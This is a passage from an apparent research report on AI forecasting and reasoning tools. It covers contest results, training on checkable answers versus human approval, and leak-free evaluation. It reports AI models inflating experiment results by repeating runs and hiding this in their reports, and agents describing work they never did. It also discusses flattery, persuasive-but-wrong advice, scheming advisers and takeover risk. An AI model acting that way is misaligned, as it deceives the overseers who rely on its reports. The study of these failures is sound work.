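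Good Judgment, which sells human forecasting, wrote in *Not So Fast* that AI had not equalled its superforecasters in work for clients. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion and called its own sample small. The Metaculus results are better evidence that AI can match good forecasters without copying them, because the professionals' answers were hidden. Even there, bots that looked up similar questions or markets tended to score somewhat higher.

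### Better models or better scaffolds

People who want good forecasts could wait for the next model if most of these gains came from better models rather than from scaffolds that somebody had to build.

Since 2024, Metaculus has run plain forecasting bots with almost the same short prompt, changing mainly the model. Each bot searches the news, makes five forecasts and submits a combined answer. In a May 2026 review of its own studies, Metaculus estimated that better models raise scores by about 0.9 points a month. It also found that the top five scaffolded bots running GPT-5 in autumn 2025 beat a plain bot running the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. That lead is equivalent to about six to twelve months of model progress, and Metaculus put the value of good scaffolding at around nine months.

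Choosing the five best bots after the contest probably overstates what a scaffold adds, because some of them were lucky. But the plain bots already had a search tool and combined several forecasts, so the comparison leaves out what those add. In a live test of another system, AIA Forecaster, removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse.

By these figures, better models should have added roughly eight or nine points between the April–June 2025 contest and the spring 2026 one, whose midpoints were about nine and a half months apart. The gap between the bots and the professionals narrowed by almost 19 points. Scaffolds, aggregation and chance account for the rest, and chance may have played a large part, since the true gap in 2025 could have been as small as 11 points.

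Combining bots into a team helped a little. In spring, the best single bot trailed the professional team by 4.5 points, while the team of ten bots trailed by 1.25. But adding weaker bots makes a team perform worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points.

Scaffolds seem to have become more valuable as models improved. Metaculus's best plain bot ranked first in early 2025, second of 96 that spring, 14th of 134 in the autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Its rank dropped partly because Metaculus kept its bots unchanged all season. Its best one used GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-ranked outside developers who answered a survey had moved to GPT-5.4. But Metaculus also thinks models have become much better at using scaffolds. This goes against a simple reading of the bitter lesson, that each new model should make scaffolds matter less.

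The lesson applies better to individual techniques. Among prize-winners in autumn 2025, bots that capped their most extreme probabilities scored higher (a correlation of 0.48), as did bots that carefully calculated past frequencies (0.38). In Metaculus's spring survey, which compared a broader group of bots, both correlations were close to zero. None of the 33 features tested had a statistically significant link with performance after correction for the number of tests, and the strongest link was with the use of a particular model, GPT-5.4. A general design can last longer, as with Cassi AI, which kept roughly the same architecture between January and July 2026 while improving how its system gathers and organises information.

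The scaffolds also took little work to build. Hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in spring 2026, and some of the top ten in the previous contest had taken less than 40 hours to build. There is therefore little reason to build a scaffold in 2027 for forecasts needed in 2029, but good reason to build one now for forecasts needed next month, because waiting for a plain model to do as well would take most of a year.

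That lead would shrink in a fast takeoff. Models gaining 0.9 points a month would take about nine months to close an eight-point gap, but only three months if they improved three times as fast. A scaffold built for one model would need frequent updates to keep any lead, though by then AI could probably make them.

### Where the bottleneck moves next

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden accept much of the redundancy argument but think it leaves out what becomes scarce once tools take little effort to build. In April 2026, they already saw development effort as a bigger constraint than model quality. They were confident that people could build several very useful tools on existing models and that nobody had done so. The Metaculus contests fit this view, since small teams got large gains from models anyone could use.

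Automated research would remove much of the shortage of development effort. Computing power would then matter more, because developers would need it to run AI researchers, test their ideas and perhaps train specialised models. Even if anyone with enough compute could build these tools, only a few companies and governments may have enough, and they would also have to want to build them. Finnveden could imagine leading AI projects continually improving their models' forecasting and strategic analysis and sharing the results with other institutions, but he could equally imagine them using AI almost entirely for technical research.

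Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden expect most tools to become fairly useful by relying on the general good sense of the underlying model. Making them excellent is harder, and ground truth would matter most at that stage. If it has to come from people, their judgement becomes a growing share of the cost as AI takes over the rest of the work. Adoption and trust would be a separate obstacle, since even an excellent tool can't help a regulator who isn't allowed to use it.

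How much early work general AI progress makes redundant depends on the tool. The case for redundancy is strongest for forecasting, because developers can measure progress, investors are probably already interested, and a good record helps win users. Even there, the most useful early work is arguably on data, such as training models that know nothing after a certain date so that people can test forecasting methods on later events whose outcomes are already known.

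Automation could make early work on tools that track misinformation more urgent. Building a good one now takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. If computing power alone becomes enough to build one, an organisation with a political agenda could build a persuasive rival just as easily. In conceptual research, such as work on which AI systems might be conscious, the main problem is that people struggle to tell a clarifying answer from a merely satisfying one. More computing power could make this worse by producing more satisfying answers.

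If this account is right, general AI progress will soon make hand-tuned prompts, fixed sequences of reasoning steps and much of the ordinary software redundant. People will still need to decide who will pay for the computing power and how outsiders will audit a tool, and general progress makes those decisions more pressing.

### From an accurate forecast to a useful one

Even excellent AI forecasts may not answer the question a decision-maker faces. Forecasting contests use questions that will resolve soon and have clear answers. But a company considering a delay wants to know what its rivals would do if it delayed and if it didn't. It will take only one of those courses, so nobody can score the forecast for the other.

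Many decisions about AI also depend on events years away. An agreement between rival governments, for example, could take years to prepare and has to hold for years afterwards. Finnveden expects short-range forecasting to improve fastest, because AI systems can write and answer as many questions about tomorrow's news as computing power allows, then mark the answers a day later. There is less data for forecasts of one to twelve months, though enough to learn which kinds of reasoning work. Beyond a year he expects almost no data, so developers would have to rely on human feedback, guided by what worked over shorter periods.

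A forecast also matters only if it could change the decision. In the earlier example of a model that nobody can withdraw, releasing it gains \$1 billion if it is safe and loses \$100 billion if it is dangerous, so release is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below about 1%. Correcting an estimate from 20% to 10% would make the forecast much more accurate but would not change the decision.

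If the true chance is 2%, a much smaller error, such as a forecast of 0.5%, leads the company to release the model and lose about \$1 billion on average. The Metaculus score penalizes that mistake by an average of only 1.3 points per question, about the same as the gap between bots and professionals in spring 2026. Because the event is so rare, showing with reasonable confidence that a forecaster who says 2% is better than one who says 0.5% would take more than 900 independent questions of this kind. The spring comparison used 99 questions of all kinds.

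## Reasoning on questions whose answers are hard to check

People can eventually score a forecast, even if it takes 900 questions to tell two good forecasters apart. But many decisions about powerful AI depend on questions of strategy, policy and ethics that nobody can score that way, or whose answers become clear only long after the decision is due.

| Question | Why nobody can check the answer quickly | What people can check instead |
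|---|---|---|
| Will an agreement signed this year still hold in ten years? | The outcome comes too late | Forecasts of the same kind over shorter periods |
| Would a rival have paused if we had? | Only one of the two options ever happens | Whether the adviser predicts the rival well in other situations |
| Does this safety argument have a serious flaw? | The flaw may show only when the safeguards fail | Whether the adviser finds flaws that experts planted in similar arguments |
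| Does an AI system have experiences that matter morally? | People disagree about what would count as evidence | Whether the facts are right and each step of the argument follows |

Each check in the right-hand column tests something easier than the question itself, so an adviser could pass it and still give bad advice.

### Training on checkable answers

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program assigns the score, for example by running the model's code against a set of tests or comparing its answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution.

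Because checking takes almost no effort, developers can make use of rare successes. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, the program finds that attempt and training reinforces whatever the model did differently. The developers need a way to recognise a solution but don't need to know how to find one, so the model can become better at the task than they are. A panel of philosophers could not read 1,000 essays on the moral status of AI to find the best one, and they would probably disagree about which essay was best.

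Broken code fails when it is run, however confidently a model presents it, although models sometimes pass a badly written test without doing the task. Cotra, speaking to 80,000 Hours, contrasted the "very hard-to-fake signal" from running code with people's opinions of a policy white paper. A reader who finds a white paper convincing can give it a thumbs-up, and developers can use such ratings to train an AI to write appealing white papers. Training an AI to carry out a year-long plan is much harder, because it takes so long to see whether the plan has succeeded.

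*RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* argues that checking a scientific theory can take even longer, decades or centuries, and that the better theory often makes worse predictions than its rival. Copernicus's sun-centred system, published in 1543, implied that nearby stars should appear to shift slightly as the Earth moves, but astronomers did not measure such a shift until 1838. A training process that rewarded only confirmed predictions would not have rewarded this prediction for almost 300 years.

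### Training on approval

When answers can't be checked automatically, developers usually rely on human judgement. Reviewers compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This works well when reviewers can tell which answer is better, but otherwise the model learns whatever wins approval, which may include sounding sure or agreeing with the reviewer.

An invented example shows how approval can favour the less accurate of two AI systems. A plain-spoken system is right 60% of the time. Reviewers approve 95% of its right answers but only 30% of its wrong ones, because its bad arguments look bad, so its approval rate is 69%. A more persuasive system is right only 50% of the time, but reviewers approve 95% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, so its approval rate is 85%. Training on approval would push a model towards the persuasive system's behaviour, raising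 its approval rate while lowering its accuracy. Scoring against known answers would instead favour the plain-spoken system, as would reviewer approval if reviewers caught more than 57% of the persuasive system's mistakes rather than 25%.

Whether approval is a good enough signal depends on how many persuasive mistakes people catch. They can catch most in a summary of a document they have read, but probably far fewer in an argument about what China would do in 2031.

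OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

Experts can also misjudge research ideas. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, describes two tests of models from 2024 and 2025. In the first, reviewers judged a language model's research ideas more novel but less feasible than researchers' own. In the second, experts carried out the ideas. The model's advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the finished projects based on human ideas higher. Training a model on the first ratings would have rewarded ideas that did worse in practice.

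### Dai's evidence and the replies

Wei Dai thinks AI is already developing unevenly for this reason. In an online discussion of how AI might improve public reasoning, he argued that it was speeding up fields where feedback is quick and easy to get, such as mathematics and coding, while helping little in philosophy, long-term strategy and even soft sciences such as economics. He said AI was also quickly getting better at manipulating people, because flattery and plausible arguments get quick feedback too.

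His evidence was mostly his own experience. He thought that five or ten years ago, people could reasonably have hoped that an AI that was faster, cheaper and far more knowledgeable than people would be a good general adviser. AI now has all those advantages. Yet he could not trust it to judge whether the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field were reasonable, even if he asked it to think hard. He had noticed little or no improvement in this, while AI had improved rapidly at mathematics and coding. He expected developers to extend RLVR to the hard sciences, technology and short practical tasks, and the remaining fields to lag.

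One person replied that general reasoning would probably improve. They said models lagged in metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking and notice when it goes wrong, but had been getting better at it, and that developers were trying several ways to speed this up. Neither this person nor Dai offered a measurement, so it is hard to test the reply against Dai's experience.

Another participant said most of the work of collective reasoning is checking and piecing together existing research: tracing where a claim came from, finding the evidence it depends on, and collecting the best arguments for and against it. If that is right, AI could help a lot without becoming a good philosopher, because people can check much of this work. The participant also thought the larger task might be getting people to try to understand things accurately, which no training method will do.

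Dai still had some hope that RLVR might work poorly outside mathematics and coding, forcing developers to find a different route to general intelligence. An AI built that way might reason at least as well as people where feedback is scarce.

Cotra also expects AI for negotiation and moral philosophy to lag, and predicted that AI would perform worse the further a task is from software engineering and machine-learning research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks", but still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

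### Open-ended research as a test

The best measurements so far come from AI research, where experts can judge the results in detail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One paper was about describing and controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, \$3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers.

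They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting shifted data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would help. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

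A run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question.

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) covers more fields, from plasma physics to computational chemistry. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up a paper and the conditions that any adequate follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Of these papers, 114 also failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

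Epoch AI's test had a clear numerical score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither model had seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

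Both models overstated their results. They reran nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by chance, and their records show they recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 wrote that the only purpose of some repeats was to "fish for better checkpoints". Its final report barely acknowledged them, and Sol's did not disclose them at all.

This complicates Dai's explanation, because the models failed even though they had a score to improve. The lack of a checkable answer therefore can't be the only reason AI struggles with open-ended work. Each attempt took hours of computing, so the models could make few of them, and a score doesn't show which new idea to try. Two newer models that had probably seen the human method during training also failed to match it, which suggests that models are weak at carrying out ideas as well as at having them.

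The inflated reports matter more for epistemic AI than the low scores do. Epoch's researchers caught the reruns because they had a score, a log of every experiment and time to read the models' reasoning. An official reading an AI's analysis of a treaty would have no comparable sign of inflation to look for.

### Evidence against the pessimistic view

Several of these results are better than experts expected. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Of the eleven who answered a question about technical failures, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents completed all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing most faults themselves. They also produced a few minor findings that interested the original authors. A search of their logs and code found no significant attempt to misrepresent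 results. The agents had started with claims that would have been easier to publish, but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them.

So dishonest reporting is not inevitable, though the contrast with Welleck's 114 failures shows how much it varies between agents and tasks.

The same experiment bears on Dai's complaint that AI can't reliably assess a paper. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the flaws that the human experts later found. One reviewer, a copy of the model working separately, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. But the reviews listed fatal and minor problems together without ranking them by importance, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. A reader new to the field would have had several AI opinions and no good way to choose between them, which is close to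 the situation Dai described.

Routine analysis looks more promising than original research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the models' work by the standards Epoch applies to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. In an earlier attempt by one of Epoch's researchers, AI failed every task, though the tasks were different. Government analysts spend much more time on work like this than on trying to publish original research, so the 65% is probably a better guide to AI's usefulness to them than the rejected papers.

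The evidence is also too weak to support the word "growing" in "growing chasm". Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan cite as their first result the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three co-authored. One round of tests can show that a gap is large, but not that it is widening. Anthropic's comparison of research judgement, described earlier, covers two dates and shows judgement improving more slowly than well-defined coding work. Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on their task than models would have a year earlier. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly, which should show whether the gap is widening.

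Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, argues that AI can improve even where answers are hard to verify. For example, AI has become better at parts of programming that no test fully captures, such as writing simple code and clear documentation. He suggests several partial tests of strategic skill. Researchers could ask an AI to predict what particular experts would conclude after long deliberation, play complex strategy games, or defend its unexpected claims in detail. They could also check whether larger models with more time to think reach different conclusions.

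These tests are all practical, but they don't show whether skill carries over to the real question. An AI that wins at Civilization may still be poor at judging what a government would do if a rival paused. AI now matches top human performance on ordinary forecasting questions, but Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how this performance declines on unusual ones, such as how one event would change the odds of another.

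Gooen's stronger point is that human advisers have the same problem. Leaders already take strategic advice that nobody can verify, from people who are often overconfident. An AI adviser could often be wrong and still be an improvement, but showing this would require some way of scoring both kinds of adviser.

### Tools that miss the truth in ways nobody notices

Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for powerful tools that steer people's thinking away from the truth without their noticing. It is a case of Goodhart's law: when people optimise a measure hard enough, it stops tracking what they wanted it to measure.

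Without ground truth, developers may find no usable training signal, and the tool will stay visibly mediocre. A worse possibility is that they find a signal that is slightly wrong but good enough to build a powerful tool, whose answers would be impressive but misleading. For instance, a system trained on philosophers' ratings could become very good at producing arguments that today's philosophers find satisfying. Forethought worries that people might rely on such a system to decide which digital minds are conscious, and then either hand the future to systems that aren't conscious or mistreat systems that are.

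This can happen without anyone intending it and without the AI wanting power. If the AI did want power, the problem would be worse, because it could mislead people only when they couldn't check its answers.

Because human ratings are expensive, developers have a strong reason to use AI judges instead. But if people can't check whether the first judge is right, they can't easily check the model it trains, the next judge built from that model, and so on. Forethought asks how to ensure that errors in the first judge shrink instead of compounding.

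In a simple model, each new judge corrects a share c of the mistaken verdicts it inherits and adds new mistakes on a share a of all questions. The error rate then settles at a/c. If each judge adds mistakes on 2% of questions and corrects half of the inherited mistakes, errors settle at 4%. If it corrects only a tenth, they settle at 20%, even if the first judge was wrong on just 10%. Developers can measure both a and c on coding problems but neither on moral questions, where successive judges might agree with each other more and more whether errors are settling at 4% or 20%.

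### Using automated research to close the gap

Cotra's answer is to direct automated research at AI's weak skills during crunch time. For example, this research might use extra training and better scaffolds to improve AI at moral philosophy. She thinks this could be worth far more effort then than it is now, because AI will be much more capable.

To improve a model's skill, researchers have to choose practice tasks, generate attempts, score them, train the model and test whether the skill carries over to real cases. Automated researchers could do most of this quickly, but they can't score an attempt when nobody knows what a good answer looks like. In the example of the two advisers, a hundred times more research labour would only produce the persuasive system sooner.

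Automated research could therefore help with some questions in the opening table more than others. For flaws in safety arguments, AI could write thousands of arguments with known mistakes and train a checker to find the mistakes, though the ones AI plants may differ from those people miss. For long-range forecasts, it could search historical data for the kinds of reasoning that worked, but research in 2028 can't reveal what will happen in 2038. For moral status, it could produce many more arguments without settling which are right.

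People make progress on questions without a quick test. Mathematicians find better definitions, and scientists notice, without running a new experiment, that a popular measure doesn't capture what they thought it did. Criticism evidently gives them some signal about what is true, and AI might learn from it too. Forethought suggests research on self-play, in which a model improves by working with or against copies of itself, as long as there is some reason to expect the process to favour truth. In a debate between two copies, for example, false claims would have to be harder to defend than true ones.

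In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers seemed better at recognising poor research than AI agents were at producing good research. If that holds generally, developers could make quick progress by training on the reviews. But both papers the reviewers assessed were bad, so reviewers that reject everything would have produced the same result. Researchers could test this now by giving the same reviewers a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers.

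Crunch time can begin before any of this is solved. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Yet people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November. AI can evidently speed up AI research a great deal while people supply the judgement.

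They would also have to supply it for Cotra's plan, by deciding which AI judges to trust and which improvements are real. Some of that takes calendar time no matter how much AI labour is available. If a strategy takes a year to play out, anyone who starts testing the AI's strategic advice at the start of a twelve-month crunch time won't get the first result until the crunch time ends.

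## Preparing data, evaluations and scaffolds in advance

Some of the data a good reasoning tool would need, such as results from tests of long-term strategy, takes years to collect. Scaffolds take only weeks to build, but they may go out of date almost as quickly.

### Latent capability

Preparation can help only if a tool's quality depends on more than the underlying model. It often does, because models have latent capability, which means they could do a task well if someone built the right support. That support might be a search tool, worked examples, a little extra training or a way to check answers. In the Metaculus contests, for instance, GPT-5 forecast much better inside the best outside developers' bots than inside Metaculus's own plain bot.

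The way developers train a model can also prevent them from using an ability it has learned. In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden imagines an AI trained to predict share prices. It might develop excellent ways of judging companies and governments, but its developers would see only its price predictions.

Finnveden prefers drawing out a model's existing abilities to adding new ones. He thinks takeover risk comes largely from latent abilities, since a misaligned model could probably use them in an attempt to take over. Drawing those abilities out shows people what the model can do and lets them use it for supervision or advice. In practice the two kinds of work are hard to separate, since training a model on forecasts may do both.

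### Records of expert judgement

A reasoning tool may need examples that nobody has written down. Forethought suggests collecting known decision-making errors to train AI that warns people before they make similar ones. It also suggests saving researchers' working notes and conversations to help automate their fields. Published papers are a poor substitute because they rarely explain why people abandoned an idea.

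Suppose a trade ministry has to decide whether to allow an export of AI chips. A useful record of the decision would contain what the officials knew that day, the options they considered, the probabilities they gave and the reasons for their choice. A year later, someone would add what happened. Developers could train a model on many such records, put a few in its prompt, or hold some back to test its advice.

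More AI labour would not speed up the collection of team discussions. A team that meets weekly produces about 50 discussions a year, and AI can transcribe and label them in minutes, but only after the meetings have happened. If recording starts in January 2027, there will be about 100 discussions by January 2029, and people will know the one-year outcome for only half of them.

Experiments on people are also slow. Finnveden wants to know which arguments, and which ways of working with AI, lead people towards the truth. Researchers can test a model on recent events that were left out of its training text, but people may already know what happened. Experiments on people therefore need questions that are still open, and researchers have to wait for the answers.

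The raw records should remain useful for many generations of models, whereas labels aimed at one model's weaknesses will quickly become outdated. The main danger is that the model learns to copy the experts' errors, including errors they all share. Reviewers who know how a decision turned out may also mistake bad luck for bad judgement, so some reviewers should assess the decision before its outcome is known. Officials may also speak less frankly if they are being recorded, or refuse to take part.

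### Evaluations

An evaluation, or benchmark, is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks measure progress, and Forethought argues that they also attract effort, because an automatic score lets an AI practise very quickly, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself, and because developers adopt well-known scores as targets. Offering a prize for a better benchmark might therefore achieve more than collecting training data directly.

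Researchers can test parts of good reasoning without knowing the right answer. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, suggests several such tests in its *Request for Proposals* for projects on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. One changes the political slant of a question's wording and checks whether the answer changes. Another has a model justify an answer, then changes the factor it cited. For example, if a model says it rejects a safety plan because the testing period is too short, lengthening the period should make the model more favourable to the plan.

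Coefficient Giving expected AI companies to fix blatant mistakes, such as invented court cases, without outside help. It was more worried about subtle biases that don't hurt sales. Mild flattery, for example, may please customers, so companies have little commercial reason to remove it. The funder hoped that public, regularly updated scores would lead developers to compete on reducing these biases too.

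A benchmark stops being informative when models reach the top score or learn the answers from their training text, though its designers can often reuse the method with new questions. It can also reward the wrong thing, since a model that is always wrong in the same way can score perfectly on consistency. Finnveden hopes that good evaluations will persuade leaders of AI companies and governments to invest in reasoning tools, but he is unsure, because people may rely more on their general impression of how clever a model is.

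### One forecasting question from start to finish

Training and testing AI forecasters takes many questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and settles them automatically, taking each question through seven steps. The paper comes from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters. One of the system's questions was whether the European Union would publish, by 31 December 2025, a regulation requiring new types of car to contain a minimum share of recycled plastic.

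1. The system starts with a "seed", such as a news article about the EU's plans. Without one, models tend to repeat themselves or suggest vague topics.
2. An AI agent searches the web and proposes up to seven rough questions. The search helps it avoid asking about events that organisers have already postponed.
3. Another agent makes the question precise. It sets the deadline, defines what counts as a minimum share and names the EU's Official Journal as the source that will settle the matter.
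4. Further agents check that research would improve a forecast, that the wording is clear and that an AI could find the answer. Only questions with top marks pass, and the system then removes duplicates.
5. An agent gathers evidence, and a model turns it into a probability, say 10%.
6. After the deadline, three agents look up what happened. If they disagree, an agent running a different model looks too.
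7. The system calculates the Brier score. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the EU missed the deadline and 0.81 if it met it.

The team's 2,500 seeds produced 14,073 questions, of which 1,499 passed the checks. The team noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always have the answer no. A model trained on thousands of questions generated this way could learn this pattern and others that nobody had noticed.

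To check the answers, an expert settled 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. Each question took 13 minutes on average, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. The researchers estimated that about 4% of their questions were too flawed to settle, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus.

The agents had trouble when they needed to search a database or confirm that a little-reported event had not happened. They gave the wrong answer on whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions lists, because they relied on Google results. Policy staff often need forecasts about obscure official acts like this.

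Even a few wrong answers can distort probability estimates for rare events. In the expert's sample, the system had recorded the wrong answer to two of the 100 yes-or-no questions. At that rate, events with a true probability of 1% would appear to happen about 3% of the time (0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02). A model trained on those records would learn to overstate small risks, which could change a decision that depends on whether the chance of disaster exceeds 1%.

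### Testing forecasts on the past

Waiting for outcomes is the slowest part of this process. Researchers can avoid the wait by past-casting, which means asking a model about events that have already happened but that it should know nothing about. If this works, they can score a ten-year forecast in seconds.

The difficulty in testing a model's forecasts on past events is keeping out later information. The model may have read about the outcome in training, or may find it in an article updated after the forecast date. Search results can also hint at the outcome, even when none of their text is from after that date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search limited to dates before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. One result explained how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of what happened that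 day.

The choice of questions can leak information too. If a company shuts down in early 2025, journalists write less about it afterwards, so questions generated from later news will rarely cover its 2025 results. A forecaster could then score well by assuming that every company it is asked about survived. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends using only questions that evaluators could have settled whatever the answer was.

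Telling a model to ignore information from after the forecast date does not work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge is too recent. The paper proposes breaking a model's explanation into separate claims and accepting only those that a program can trace to a source from before that date.

Small leaks of later knowledge have large effects on forecasting scores. Suppose a model without that knowledge would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. Its Brier score is 0.36, where lower is better. If faint memories of the outcome move the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. That is three-quarters of the improvement that perfect memory would bring. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives this as a general rule for leaks that pull a forecast towards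 the truth.

Zhang and Stadie also show that a common check for leaks is unreliable. Researchers often compare a model's scores on events before and after its training data end, and suspect a leak if the earlier scores are better. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on events after that date, so the outcomes couldn't have been in the training data. Four models still did significantly better on the earlier questions, measured against a crowd forecast, because models know more about the period close to the end of their training data. Researchers therefore can't distinguish this legitimate advantage from a leak just by comparing earlier and later scores. Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden jump at the cutoff date, or comparing the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes.

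Test designers also have to choose between realism and keeping out information from after the forecast date. *FutureSim* (2026) replays 88 days of news to AI agents, which can read only articles published up to the simulated date and can't use the web. Its archive holds 7.36 million articles, but the agents can't find anything its designers left out. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a test called FABench that also lets agents search the live web for material from before the forecast date. This is closer to how a real forecaster works, but later information can leak in more ways.

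Each new model is trained on more recent text, so, as *Hindcast* (2026) points out, the answer to a past-casting question that is safe for this year's models may be in the training data of next year's. A fixed set of questions therefore lasts perhaps a year or two, while methods for dating documents and generating new questions should last much longer. FABench is designed so that people can rerun its process with later dates.

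### Models that have read only old text

Researchers can also prevent leaks by training a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built chat models this way for financial research. Their results give a lower bound on how well AI can forecast, because none of the success can come from remembering the outcome. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve small models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Researchers could in principle test these on events from a month to a decade after a model's cutoff.

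In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained on English text from before 1931. They measured the model's surprisal (how improbable it rates a text) on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They hope to use such models to study how forecasts get worse over longer periods and whether larger models do better.

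It was hard to keep later information out of the training data, even with printed books. An earlier version of talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and the later version had also learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from misdated documents, or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

Poor scans also make training less efficient. In controlled experiments, a model trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to about 70%. Newer AI scanning tools were more accurate but sometimes inserted modern facts.

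Teaching a model trained on old text to converse can also introduce modern ideas, because developers usually use examples from a modern AI. After training with feedback from a modern AI, an early version of talkie started answering in numbered lists like those in internet articles. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *A Language Model from 1913* by building every training answer from historical documents, using only words from the source passage and from a short list of common words such as "the".

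The resulting models are still weak. Luo and colleagues report that theirs answered 43% of the questions on an easy science test correctly, compared with 77% for a modern model a little over half its size. Part of that gap may come from questions that would make no sense to a reader in 1913. When Levine and colleagues removed such questions from their own tests, the gap between talkie and an otherwise identical modern model roughly halved. They estimated that they could eventually collect enough old text to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT, but such a model would still be far less capable than those whose advice governments might use.

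Finnveden suggests a more ambitious approach: training a large modern model on its text in date order. Copies saved during training would each know the world only up to a certain date, and the model would get constant practice at predicting what came next. But developers often train on good text more than once, which conflicts with keeping it in order, and they are reluctant to risk an expensive training run on an untested method. Small trials now could make such a run possible later. A company would have to decide before the run began, so an urgent request during crunch time would probably come too late.

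### A laboratory for long-range forecasts

In the same essay for Forethought, Finnveden sketches a way to combine these pieces. Systems that forecast the next few days would learn rules of thumb from automatically generated questions, but might be unable to put many of those rules into words.

Researchers could test different ways of reasoning on forecasts of events one to twelve months away. They could tell one copy of a model to reason by analogy, another to start from how often similar events have happened, and a third to work through each actor's incentives. They would check that each copy used its assigned method, see which method scored best on which questions, and train later systems on the best examples.

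Forecasts beyond a year would depend on human feedback, and people would use the laboratory to learn which kinds of reasoning to reward. Finnveden therefore wants its lessons in a form people can understand, such as "arguments from analogy tend to work well". Nobody could safely apply a 100,000-word prompt to longer forecasts without knowing why it worked. *WorldReasoner* (2026) has some of what such a laboratory would need, since it scores the evidence and reasoning behind a forecast as well as the probability.

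The laboratory could also test whether AI can deceive its users. One team would make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible, and another would make forecasts with its help. If the forecasters made terrible forecasts and noticed nothing wrong, people should assume that a scheming AI could mislead them about the distant future too.

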